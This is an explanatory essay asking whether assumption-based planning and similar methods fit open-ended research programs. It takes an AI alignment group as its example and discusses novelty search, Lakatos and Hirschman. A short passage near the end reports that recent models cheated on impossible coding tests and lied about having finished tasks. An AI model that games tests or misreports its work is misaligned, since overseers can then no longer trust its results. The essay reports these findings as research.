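# Do assumption-surfacing methods built for operational plans fit open-ended research programs?

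## What the methods do and what they expect of a plan

Assumption-surfacing methods are structured exercises that make a plan's unstated premises explicit so that people can check them. The most fully documented is assumption-based planning (ABP). James Dewar and Morlie Levin, analysts at the American policy research institute RAND, began work on it in 1987 to solve a planning problem for the United States Army, according to Dewar's guide to the method, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). Planners have since applied it in all four US military services, in at least two foreign militaries, and in businesses, universities and a water district. Two shorter, related exercises are the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed, and the key assumptions check, which intelligence analysts use. All of these methods come from organizations that had a plan, or at least a settled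 judgment, to examine, and a research program may have neither.

Suppose a funder asks a research group to list the assumptions its agenda rests on. The group works on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and is looking for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot check directly. One member expects the listed assumptions to become commitments that nobody will dare revise. Another suspects that the group has spent two years building on a belief it never examined, and would start the list tomorrow. A third would gladly do an exercise of this kind, but not one designed for an army. None of them knows whether the list will help, and the answer depends in large part on what the methods ask people to do.

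### Finding the assumptions

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), an earlier RAND report with the same title as the book, divides the method into five steps. Planners identify the important assumptions in a plan, work out which are vulnerable, define signposts that would warn of failure, define shaping actions, and define hedging actions. The report addresses planners who usually extrapolated trends to a single most likely future and prepared for that. Dewar and colleagues thought extrapolation worked well enough when that future had roughly a 50 percent chance or better, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, no single forecast looked that likely. ABP therefore starts from what planners can find out, which is what their present plan assumes. It strengthens an existing plan but does not produce one.

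Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organization's operations or plans. They deliberately leave truth out of the definition, so "The Russian army will be the most significant military threat" goes on the list even though a planner may insist it is a fact. Some assumptions are explicit, because a superior ordered planners to make them or because the planners chose to. Others are implicit, either because planners don't recognize them or because they suppress them. For example, an Army document is unlikely to discuss whether there will still be a separate Army in 15 years.

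Most assumptions in this broad sense, such as that the tectonic plates will stay roughly where they are, don't matter for planning. ABP covers only important assumptions, meaning those whose negation would force significant changes in the plan. This can be called the negation test. "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" fails the test, because the Army would operate in much the same way if it had to fight alone, even though it had spent a great deal of money preparing to fight beside allies. "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective" passes, because the plan would fail if it were false. Dewar and his coauthors warned readers in 1993 that this is an unusual meaning of "important", and Dewar later switched to "load-bearing".

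To find load-bearing assumptions, planners work backward from choices. A decision to stress offensive over defensive operations, for example, implies a belief that future conditions will favor attack. A promise to produce the best possible soldiers reveals no such belief, because an army would want good soldiers in any plausible future. Identifying implicit assumptions takes more patience. The analyst has to show where the plan relies on long-range weapons, say, and how it would suffer without them, and then point out that it doesn't cover what to do in that case. At this stage, Dewar and colleagues would rather have too many assumptions than too few, though they concede that 2,000 is clearly too many, and they want an organization's leaders to have a say in any cut.

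Their main example is Army 21, the process the Army's Training and Doctrine Command used to think about how the Army would fight up to 30 years ahead. The field manual then in force was due for revision, so the analysts chose to analyze the draft concept on which the Army expected to base the next one, the AirLand Battle-Future Umbrella Concept, which looked up to 15 years ahead. They set September 1990 as the cutoff date for documents. The drafting team at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, happened to have just delivered its final output, so its members were free to answer questions. The analysts read the documents, identified about two dozen assumptions, and discussed them with the drafters until both sides agreed on 23, of which 15 were explicit and eight were implicit.

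The report prints nine of the 23 assumptions as a sample, including the expectations that the Army will conduct joint operations with the other services and that opposing forces will intermingle on the battlefield. Looking back, the authors judged that only the implicit assumptions among the nine were arguably important by their own definition. One of these was that the United States would have at least rough parity with any enemy in long-range weapons. So most of the assumptions the drafters wrote down were ones the plan did not need. This is a judgment on one document by the people who invented the method, but it is a decent reason to look beyond the list a team would produce on its own.

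### What could break them

ABP counts an assumption as vulnerable if a plausible event would break it within the planning time horizon, the farthest date the planners consider. The horizon matters because every assumption is vulnerable given unlimited time.

Dewar and colleagues call the events that might break assumptions "elements of change". Each must differ from today's world, be plausible within the planning horizon, and bear on the organization's plans. Planners ask what could happen rather than predict what will. For decades, for example, the Army based its concept on the assumption that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, public opinion at home forced a withdrawal, or the threat disappeared. The threat did disappear, though nobody would have ranked that as the most plausible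 of these possibilities.

For Army 21, the analysts collected elements of change with a Delphi survey, a RAND technique that gathers expert opinion in rounds so that no dominant member can steer the group. They asked each participant to imagine waking from 30 years' sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war, and to guess the Army's roles, missions and operational concept. Before guessing, the participant could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The analysts wanted these questions rather than the guesses, because an expert who asks whether the United States is still the world's policeman has named something that could change and would matter to the Army. They hoped that withholding three decades of news would stop participants from simply extending current trends.

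In the first round, the participants wrote their questions alone. They then saw everyone's questions and wrote ten more. In the final round, they ranked their own questions and explained how each related to the Army's concept. Sixteen people began and 14 finished. All of them were at RAND, and almost half were serving Army officers on a fellowship.

Next, the people who had run the survey met with those who had listed the assumptions, to find questions whose answers would invalidate an assumption on the list. They carried forward four question-assumption pairs, each with a supporting question to add detail.

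| Assumption in the Army's concept | Survey question that points to its failure | Supporting question |
|---|---|---|
| The Army will continue to play a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman, alone or as the main power? | Has the United Nations become cohesive and strong enough to enforce sanctions? |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation have a military force that could pose a threat to the United States? | Is there a rival superpower able to destroy the United States? |
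| AirLand Battle-Future will cover most Army operations | Did the Army take on more domestic missions? | Are there environmental threats severe enough to make the United States intervene? |
| US long-range weapons will be militarily effective | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport? | Do projectile weapons still dominate the battlefield? |

Dewar and colleagues admit that they had no systematic procedure for making these matches and that their approach let in biases. They think that consulting the drafters and more than a dozen experts reduced the problem. Perhaps it did, but a different group might well have carried forward four other pairs, and they could not have used the method to discover that they were wrong.

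### Watching, shaping and hedging

A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. It must be unambiguous, and it must be genuine, since an opponent may stage a false one. The Army 21 participants met these requirements more easily for weapons technology than for world politics.

A shaping action is something the organization does in the current planning cycle to control whether an assumption fails. Usually the aim is to protect the assumption, but planners who would prefer that it fail can try to make that happen. A hedging action is something the organization does now to be better prepared if the assumption fails anyway. Dewar illustrates the difference with the example of someone who has a dinner date on Friday night and an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage is a shaping action, while asking a neighbor today whether you could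 borrow theirs on Friday is a hedging action.

The report's most complete business case concerns the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, and Dewar and colleagues take it from Peter Schwartz's book on scenario planning. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. An informal European agreement helped keep prices high by limiting the Soviet share of the market to 35 percent. If relations between the Soviet Union and NATO thawed, the limit might be lifted and large amounts of cheap Soviet gas would enter the market. Shell's planners therefore watched for the rise of particular reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, the company worked harder to cut the cost of the platform and declined to buy other oil companies at premium prices, as its competitors were doing. When oil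 prices fell, Shell could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months before. As a shaping action, it also researched a cleaner gasoline that might sell at a higher price even in a collapsed market. The case may not be typical, since books on planning tend to report successes.

Hedging takes the most work because planners have to rethink the plan as though the assumption had already failed. The Army held a three-day workshop where participants built a fictional world around each of the four broken assumptions. In the world where the Army no longer plays a primary role in global stability, they redesigned the whole service: a small combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for domestic assistance and training, and an active-duty component to train the reserves. They preferred this world to the present one and looked for shaping actions to bring it about, even though that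 meant making one of the plan's assumptions fail.

No organization can carry out every action at once, so Dewar and colleagues offer a rule for timing. An action can wait for the signpost if there will be a warning that the assumption is failing and the warning will leave enough time to act. It can also wait if there will be no warning but the organization could still act fast enough after the failure. Any other action is a candidate for doing now.

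They also limit how many futures planners must consider. With *M* pairs of assumptions and vulnerabilities, there are 2^*M* − 1 possible combinations of failures, so the four Army 21 pairs would give 15 worlds. ABP considers each failure separately, which leaves four, and adds a combination only if planners can show that it needs attention. This simplification is sensible for Army doctrine. It is less obviously safe for a research agenda, where if one belief about how a system works is mistaken, several others may be wrong as a result.

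### Two shorter exercises

The premortem comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. A team that already knows its plan imagines that the plan has failed disastrously, and its members give reasons for the failure. *The Pre-Mortem*, a National Weather Service handout based on Klein's work, allows about an hour for the exercise. McDermott (2023) first encountered it at a project kickoff with Klein and remembers that it got everyone talking, but only trials can show whether the discussion identifies the right problems.

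The key assumptions check is a method used in intelligence analysis. Artner, Girven and Bruce define it in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* as a systematic effort to identify and question the assumptions that guide an analyst's reading of the evidence. It doesn't need a plan of action, because it examines a judgment about the world. Both exercises now appear in UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook*, the manual of a US Army school that trains people to challenge their own side's thinking.

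### Operational plans and open-ended research

An open-ended research program is a sustained line of research that may revise its own goal, methods and measures of success as it learns. Much research falls outside this definition. A late-stage drug trial, for example, normally fixes its outcome measure and sample size before treatment begins, and for planning purposes it is more like a military operation than the alignment group's work.

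AirLand Battle-Future was a fixed, dated text, and its drafters could explain what they had meant, even though they were unsure about a great deal in the world. Dewar calls ABP a "post-planning" tool for an already developed plan. Dewar grants that planning never really ends, but says it usually freezes for long enough that managers can approve the result. A research group can freeze its agenda too, typically when it applies for money, but the frozen version may not describe what the group will go on to do.

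The alignment group's agenda might rest on the belief that people can learn to supervise very capable systems by practicing on weaker ones. The negation test works here as it did at Fort Leavenworth. If the belief is false, the group should drop most of its experiments, so the belief is load-bearing. But if the group concludes six months in that supervision was the wrong aim, and that it should study how to limit what a system can do while nobody is watching, the old belief will no longer matter much, even if it is true. Dewar and colleagues expect the list of important assumptions to grow with each planning cycle, because an important assumption stays important unless events overtake it. The research group's list can also change because the group has learned what it is trying to achieve.

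Armies also revise their doctrine, so the contrast is one of degree. By the time the 1993 report came out, the Umbrella Concept had been renamed and was being revised again. But the analysts could ignore those changes by choosing a cutoff date, and their results still made sense. A research group that did the same might get a careful analysis of an agenda it no longer followed.

### Three presumptions to test

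People who doubt that these methods suit research tend to have in mind three things that the methods seem to presume:

1. The plan has a fixed goal, so that planners can tell which changes would help and which would hurt.
2. The planners know what actions they intend to take, so that they can work back from each action to the beliefs behind it.
3. Signposts are observable, so that a failing assumption gives some clear sign in time for the planners to respond.

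These claims about the methods may be wrong. The workshop is evidence against the need for a fixed goal, since its participants started with one picture of the Army and came away preferring another. Dewar and colleagues even recommend ABP especially for planning in which the goals are unclear. But planners seem to need some idea of what they want before they can choose between protecting an assumption and helping it to fail. A team running a premortem has a similar need, because it will struggle to imagine failure if it cannot say what success would be.

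The presumption of known actions looks stronger, because analysts find assumptions by reasoning back from a plan's choices, and a group that does not know its next experiment has fewer choices to work from. RAND had a similar problem with Force XXI, the Army's later effort to define itself for the next century. Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) found the plan incomplete and had to modify ABP, adding a "rationalization" step that tried to connect the plan's assumptions about the future with the actions it recommended. So ABP can handle gaps if the analysts do some reconstruction. But Force XXI did at least recommend actions. Where those are missing too, a method such as discovery-driven planning, which was designed for new business ventures, may be the better starting point.

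The alignment group may not get a useful signpost in time. If its central belief concerns systems more capable than any that exist, the first clear sign of failure may come from the very system it was worried about. The group can still use other parts of ABP. Finding load-bearing assumptions and asking what could break them require no signposts, and Dewar and colleagues allow an organization to stop after any step. Under their timing rule, the group should consider hedging now if no warning will come and there would be no time to act after the failure.

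## The case that listing assumptions early makes research rigid

One member of the alignment group expected the listed assumptions to become commitments that nobody would dare revise. Some computer experiments with mazes, a theory of how scientists treat their central ideas, and a long argument among economists about dams and paper mills could support this view. None of this work concerns ABP, so it is unclear how much of it applies to a list of premises.

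### Stepping stones that don't resemble the goal

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman hold that people reach ambitious goals through "stepping stones", earlier discoveries that look nothing like the goal. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a short forum review of their book, uses the computer as an example. Someone who set out to build one a thousand years ago would probably not have started with vacuum tubes. Vacuum tubes were an important step toward the first computer, but they came out of research on electricity and radio waves. Anyone who had judged that research by its progress toward a computer would have stopped it.

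Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extend the complaint to the way scientists fund each other. If a chemist has a hunch that two substances would react interestingly if mixed, they write, few other scientists will consider the idea unless the chemist can predict the reaction. In their view, requiring a hypothesis is much like requiring an objective, because the hypothesis certifies the project as worth pursuing and lets other people judge later whether it succeeded. The funder wants something uncomfortably similar from the alignment group. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a related objection to asking researchers for a theory of change, an account of the steps by which their work is supposed to lead to its intended effect. Stanley and Lehman think objectives work well for modest pursuits, such as raising a factory's efficiency by 5 percent, and direct their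 argument at ambitious goals that nobody is sure of reaching. Open-ended research programs mostly have goals of this kind.

The evidence in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) starts with evolutionary computation, in which a computer generates a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. The score normally measures how close a candidate comes to the objective. The search can reach a dead end, where every small change to a candidate lowers its score even though the real solution lies somewhere else. *Abandoning Objectives* calls a problem deceptive if following the score tends to lead to such dead ends.

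Their alternative, novelty search, changes the score and leaves the rest of the procedure alone:

1. The experimenters decide what counts as a candidate's behavior. For a robot in a maze, they chose the place where it ends up.
2. The computer runs each candidate and records its behavior.
3. It finds the *k* most similar behaviors, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones, and averages their distances from the new behavior. The novelty score of a candidate *x* with nearest neighbors *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ is therefore ρ(*x*) = (dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)) / *k*. If *k* is 3 and the neighbors lie at distances of 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3.
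4. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the behavior enters the archive, so later candidates earn little by repeating it.
5. The highest-scoring candidates reproduce, with random changes.
6. The computer checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

The score does not depend on the goal. Lehman and Stanley use a two-legged robot to explain how this can work. At first the robot earns credit for falling over in new ways. Once it runs out of easy ways to fall, it can earn more only by staying upright for a while, and eventually by walking.

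In the main experiment, small neural networks steered a simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The objective-based search scored each robot by its straight-line distance from the goal at the end of the run. Novelty search differed only in how it scored robots, and a control condition assigned scores at random. The harder of the two mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot had to move well away from the goal to reach it. The experimenters later removed two outer walls from that maze, which let robots wander into empty space.

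| Maze | Runs solved by novelty search | Runs solved by objective-based search | Runs solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, and objective-based search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, objective-based search worked no better than choosing at random. The paper reports three successes for it there, though a later passage reports four. Novelty search also did better with a simulated walking robot, which traveled 4.04 meters on average over 50 runs, against 2.88 meters for robots selected for distance.

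People can also find things without aiming for them that they often miss when they try. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures by choosing the ones they like, then publish them for others to build on. Users have found faces, cars and butterflies this way, though most of the close ancestors of these pictures look like something else. Users who aim for a particular kind of image often fail. When researchers set finished Picbreeder images as targets, the same algorithm couldn't effectively evolve them again. Picbreeder is closer to research than a maze is, because people follow their own interests and build on one another's results. But unlike research, its pictures don't rest on beliefs that could turn out to be false.

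### From objectives to premises

The objective-based search failed because the computer threw away candidates that scored badly, so the maze result would count against listing assumptions only if somebody used the list to decide which work to drop. The alignment group can write down its belief that people can learn to supervise very capable systems by practicing on weaker ones, and still spend a month on an odd result that has nothing to do with supervision.

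Lehman and Stanley also had to state premises before novelty search could run. They had to define what makes two behaviors different, and they warn that this choice biases the search. They then did something very like the negation test. Suspecting that novelty search relied on the maze being enclosed, they removed the walls, and it went from succeeding in nearly every run to succeeding in one in 20. When they described a robot's behavior by its distance from the goal instead of its final position, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Limiting the archive to 250 entries did no harm, and neither did recording a robot's position 200 times per run. They learned which premises the method depended on without making the search less exploratory.

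Later researchers found the same dependence. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains" and that describing behaviors is its most challenging part. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns about behavior spaces that are vast or include dimensions irrelevant to the task, and adds an objective back in to compensate. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) describes several ways to combine novelty search with an objective, including one that uses novelty search to create a diverse pool of candidates and then an objective to find solutions among them. Lehman and Stanley themselves suggest refining the results of novelty search with an objective, and say it would be a mistake to conclude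 that novelty search is "better".

They also tested how the methods handle harder problems, running each method ten times on each of 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the other methods. But no method reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps. These results give a research group that needs one particular answer to a hard problem little reason to expect to find it, whichever way it searches.

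A commenter on the forum review objects that a route-finding algorithm with a good estimate of the remaining distance would solve the maze efficiently, so perhaps the experiment shows only that straight-line distance is a bad measure. That seems partly right, since a score based on distance along the corridors would have misled the robot far less. But to calculate that score, the experimenters would have needed to know the way through the maze, and a research group is still looking for the equivalent of that route. The group can still notice that its measure of progress rests on a premise. In the maze, the premise was that a robot close to the goal in a straight line has little left to do. The alignment group may be making a similar assumption, that better supervision of today's models brings it closer to supervising much stronger ones, and it would be useful to write that down.

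The case of the chemist with the hunch is a harder objection to answer. If the chemist has no premises yet, a rule that every proposal must list some will result in either an invented list or no experiment. In an article from UCF, the university where the two did their early work, Stanley blames a culture of "accountability" that has left people afraid to let anyone work without knowing where the work leads. His complaint is mostly about what funders do with plans. Still, a list might narrow a team's attention even if no funder sees it. The maze experiments can't settle whether it does, because they tested simulated robots rather than people working from a list.

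### Protecting a young program

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos gave a different reason for not examining central premises too soon. In "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970), he argued that scientists work within research programs, each with a "hard core" of central claims that they decide to treat as irrefutable for the time being. When a prediction fails, they blame an auxiliary assumption in the "protective belt" around the core. The hard core of Newton's program was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians looked for an unknown planet or a measurement error before they doubted the law of gravitation.

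Lakatos argued that good science has to work this way because young programs are full of failures. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. He then let the sun move, added other planets, and gave the bodies size. He knew the early models were false, so he would have learned little about whether his laws were true by comparing those models with observations.

Lakatos's example of the chemist William Prout makes the danger clearer. In 1815 Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine's weight came out at about 35.5, and better measurements didn't remove the discrepancy. A planner using ABP would have taken chlorine for a clear signpost that the assumption was failing. In the 20th century, physicists discovered that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same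 element with different masses, in this case close to 35 and 37. Prout had been roughly right, but 19th-century chemists had no way to see how. If every program had to put its central premise at risk in its first few years, some good ones would be abandoned because of similar anomalies.

The best reply is that scientists can name the hard core without abandoning it. They can hardly protect it deliberately without naming it, because they need to know which claims to keep and which to revise when a prediction fails. The chlorine case gives some support for listing assumptions. The chemists' mistaken assumption was in the protective belt. They supposed that chemical methods could separate any two different elements, so they kept purifying their chlorine and kept getting an atomic weight of 35.5. Listing that assumption would not have given them the idea of isotopes, but it might have given them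 something to question other than Prout's hypothesis.

ABP does not fit research perfectly. An army can sometimes take a shaping action to keep an assumption true, such as buying better long-range weapons, but a chemist cannot make atomic weights whole numbers. A scientific program can postpone judgment on a premise while preparing for the possibility that it is wrong, which is closer to hedging. Lakatos also thought that a hard core forms slowly, through trial and error, so a list from the first month may name the wrong core. A research group should date its list and expect to rewrite it.

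Lakatos did not think scientists should protect a program forever. He called a program progressive if changes to it lead to predictions of new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. In a degenerating program, scientists only adjust the theory afterward to fit results they already have. The alignment group could apply this test if it revises its supervision technique after each failure. If the revisions let it predict where supervision will break down on the next model, and it is sometimes right, that is a good sign. If each revision only accounts for the last failure, the belief behind the program is in trouble even though no single experiment has refuted it. But the group can make this judgment only if it recorded what it believed and predicted beforehand, because otherwise it could easily mistake an explanation for a prediction.

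Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, objected that these signs have no practical use without a time limit, because a degenerating program may always recover. Lakatos accepted that people could rationally stay with such a program as long as they admitted its poor record. But in "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions" (1971), he wrote that journals should refuse papers that merely defend a degenerating program, and that research foundations should refuse to fund it. So Lakatos supports being patient with a new program, but not indefinitely.

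### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman went further and suggested that planners may be better off not knowing what lies ahead. In the 1960s he studied 11 development projects and concluded that planners tend to underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve problems, and that these two errors offset each other. If planners saw the difficulties clearly but still doubted their ability, they would turn down projects that would have succeeded. Hirschman called this principle the "hiding hand".

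One of Hirschman's cases was the Karnaphuli Paper Mill in what is now Bangladesh. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) recounts that 85 percent of the bamboo forests meant to supply the mill died around the time it began operating. The managers found other sources of pulp and ended up with a more diverse supply. Hirschman thought that if the planners had known about the risk, they would probably not have approved the mill, and thousands of jobs would never have existed.

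Hirschman's argument counts against assumption-surfacing methods because a list of assumptions corrects only one of the two errors he described. People can write down the ways a project might fail, but they can't write down solutions that nobody has invented. A group that lists its assumptions may therefore see its difficulties accurately and still underestimate its ingenuity, which is the combination Hirschman feared.

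Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, is the main critic of Hirschman's hiding hand principle. Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019) quotes his summary of how such projects go, "Over budget, over time, over and over again." Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that there is also a Malevolent Hiding Hand, under which planners underestimate the difficulties and overestimate their ability to deal with them. This is a version of the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about one's own projects. Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's principle on 2,062 infrastructure projects built between 1927 and 2013, compared with Hirschman's 11. He reasoned that if Hirschman was right, projects should typically exceed their expected benefits by more than they exceed their budgets. His *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018)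 reports that about one-fifth of the projects did so. His earlier paper, *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), concluded that ignorance leads people to start projects they should not have started.

Hirschman's defenders did not accept Flyvbjerg's test. Lepenies (2018) blamed the statistical method and thought the principle was sound. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called the test a straw man and found it ironic that Flyvbjerg had used cost-benefit analysis to refute a principle that Hirschman devised against cost-benefit analysis. Ika also complained that Flyvbjerg had left out unintended effects, costs and benefits over a project's full life, and the problem-solving that interested Hirschman. In a sample of 161 World Bank projects, Ika looked for ones that failed as exercises in management but succeeded as projects, and found that the hiding hand prevailed.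 Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins then examined 43 World Bank hydropower dams. They classed 33 percent as cases of the benevolent hiding hand, which gained $11.259 billion, and 21 percent as cases of the malevolent one, which lost $2.335 billion.

Flyvbjerg replied that the hiding hand exists but is not typical. He and Ika agree that knowing when it works would be useful. *Abolish, Accept, Apply* (Thiel and Grabher, 2023) describes a later proposal that both the hiding hand and the planning fallacy hold. These positions are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests, and the different results may depend a good deal on which projects each researcher counted.

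The World Bank samples are poorly suited to showing the benefits of ignorance, because the Bank appraises projects before it pays for them. Parra López (2026), in *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals*, compared predicted and actual returns on transport projects financed by three development banks, including the World Bank. Most measures showed no bias in expected profitability, and few projects lost money. National governments seem to do worse. Parra López cites a French review in which 10 of 13 projects fell short of their expected profitability and five had negative returns. The paper attributes the banks' better record to rules that have them appraise projects sponsored by others and review the results afterward. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers transport projects rather than dams, but the hiding hand appears to work best among projects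 that somebody examined carefully in advance. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins say they are not arguing for poorer appraisals. They want planners to stop rejecting promising projects merely because some risks remain unknown.

Parra López also suspects that over-optimistic forecasts come more from strategic misrepresentation than from honest error. If so, some of the planners in these datasets knew about the difficulties and reported lower figures to get approval.

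A more basic problem is that the tests include only projects that went ahead. Hirschman's claim is about the projects that well-informed planners would have refused, and nobody can count those by studying finished dams. His idea therefore remains possible, but the evidence gives little reason to rely on it.

Research also differs from construction in two ways. A few large successes may make up for many failures, so even a one-in-five success rate might be acceptable. But a research group can usually stop after six months without losing much, while a half-built dam generates no electricity. If little is lost by stopping, people who know about the difficulties can try anyway, and they have less need of a hiding hand to get them started.

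A group that worries the list will discourage it can also add its pessimistic assumptions, such as "if this technique fails, we will have nothing else to try." These may be just as wrong as the optimistic ones, and ABP's hedging step could help test them. At Karnaphuli, that step would have meant asking where else the mill could get its pulp. The planners might have lost their nerve, as Hirschman believed, or they might have found the other sources earlier.

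### Stating, testing and enforcing

The charge that assumption lists make research rigid conflates three things people can do with an assumption. They can state it, writing it down so that others can examine it. They can test it early, spending time and money to check whether it is true before the program has developed very far. Or they can enforce it, making money, jobs or permission to continue depend on the assumption being true or on a promised result.

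Most of the case against the methods is about testing and enforcing assumptions. The objective-based maze search did badly because the computer enforced a measure of progress on every candidate in every generation. Lakatos worried about scientists who test a hard core too soon and take the first failures as final. The demand to state something harms Stanley and Lehman's chemist because support depends on the statement. Only Hirschman's argument gives a reason to avoid knowing the assumptions, and the evidence for it is the least settled.

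In an afternoon, the alignment group could write down its belief about practicing on weaker systems. Testing the belief would take months, and a failure might reflect a clumsy technique rather than a false belief. If the funder made renewal depend on a positive result within a year, the group would have good reason to choose an easy experiment or to word the belief so vaguely that no result could count against it. It might also keep quiet about a change of goal. The list would then misrepresent what the members believed.

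A defender of the rigidity charge can answer that a document a group writes for its own discussion can end up in a renewal file, and that researchers who expect this will write it with the funder in mind. This is a serious worry, and field evidence on milestones and scientific freedom bears on it more directly than any maze experiment. The group could reduce the risk by keeping the first list to itself, or by agreeing with the funder that revising an assumption will not count against the group.

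A research group has to judge case by case whether to test its central belief early. If a cheap experiment could clearly show that the belief is false, Lakatos's argument gives little reason to delay it. If the experiment would probably produce a result the group could not yet interpret, like chlorine's atomic weight of 35.5, the group would do better to write the belief down, note what would change its mind, and carry on for now.

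## The case that research needs these methods most

One member of the alignment group wanted to start the list the next day, because they suspected the group had spent two years building on a belief it had never examined. The general argument is that the less people know about their work, the more of their plan consists of assumptions. Researchers also tend to wait a long time to find out that an assumption was wrong. A research group can therefore lose years to a mistaken premise, so assumption-surfacing methods should be most useful in research.

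### Ignorance and slow feedback

A firm opening its twentieth bakery can base most of its forecast on the accounts of the other nineteen, and has to guess at only a few things. The alignment group has no comparable record, so its plan consists mostly of assumptions about how future AI systems will work, what people will be able to check, and how far results on today's models will carry over.

A group that knows less makes more assumptions, but it also has more trouble noticing them. Even the Army's drafters, who knew their own organization well, wrote down mostly assumptions that their concept did not need.

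The step about feedback seems stronger. Shell's planners could look up the price of gas any day. Researchers get quick feedback too, but mostly on things like whether the code runs, whether reviewers like the paper, and whether the technique beats last month's version. A group can do well on all of these for years while the belief underlying its agenda is false. Because later experiments build on earlier ones, many lose their value at once if that belief turns out to be false.

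Stanley and Lehman would draw a different conclusion from the same ignorance, but their argument concerns a group's goals more than its assumptions. Needing these methods doesn't show that they work, and the evidence that they do is thin.

### Six assumptions that other sciences can make

Adam Shimi, a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, made an early version of this case for alignment in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022). Epistemological vigilance is the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's theories, models and experiments. Shimi took the phrase from three French sociologists, who had borrowed it from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. In Shimi's example of what happens without this habit, researchers ask children to sort their play into three categories the researchers chose beforehand, then treat the result as confirming the categories.

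Shimi lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without trouble, and gives a reason to doubt each one in alignment. He uses "optimization" to mean, roughly, a system's ability to figure things out and change the world.

| Assumption | What it allows in other fields | Shimi's reason for doubt in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Engineers design a bridge for a known range of loads | Nobody has found a useful limit on how much optimization a future AI system could do |
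| Direct access | Researchers experiment on the thing they are studying | The systems that cause the worry do not exist yet |
| Iteration | Engineers fail safely and try again | A single failure could be catastrophic |
| Relaxed ergodicity | Physicists predict a gas's future by averaging over its possible behaviors now | Strong optimization can bring about outcomes that are very improbable today |
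| Closedness | Experimenters isolate one effect from the rest of the world | A capable system could exploit whatever the simplified model left out |
| Newtonian response | An intervention has a straightforward, predictable effect | A system blocked on one path may reach the same result by another |

Other fields manage without one or more of these assumptions. Archaeologists have no direct access to the past. Attackers can break a secure computer by measuring its processor's power use, which the designers' model may have ignored. Cancer cells can adapt when a drug blocks some of their signaling pathways but not others. Shimi thinks alignment is unusual because all six assumptions are in doubt at once. The Apollo engineers, by contrast, had engines that shook and seams that evaporated, but they could keep testing and fixing until things stopped breaking.

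He also points out that the doubts reinforce one another. If nobody can bound what a system might do, nobody can say how bad a failed first attempt would be, so trial and error isn't safe. In that case, researchers can't wait until the systems exist to study them.

Shimi wants anyone who relies on one of the six assumptions to argue for it, but he doesn't ask readers to accept that all six fail. In an appendix, he says that Conjecture itself was more pessimistic and held that each would fail by default.

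The doubt about direct access has weakened since 2022. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' reports on two recent models given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29 percent of samples. Researchers can now study this kind of misbehavior, but they still have to assume that what they learn applies to much stronger systems, so the doubt about relaxed ergodicity remains.

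Shimi's list is less specific than what ABP would produce. His six items are assumptions about scientific method in general, but the negation test needs a particular plan, which the alignment group has. The group's belief about practicing on weaker systems assumes that those systems are a guide to strong ones, and perhaps also that there will be time to correct mistakes. If the group used Shimi's list as prompts, it would probably find both assumptions within an hour.

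### Agendas without a shared test

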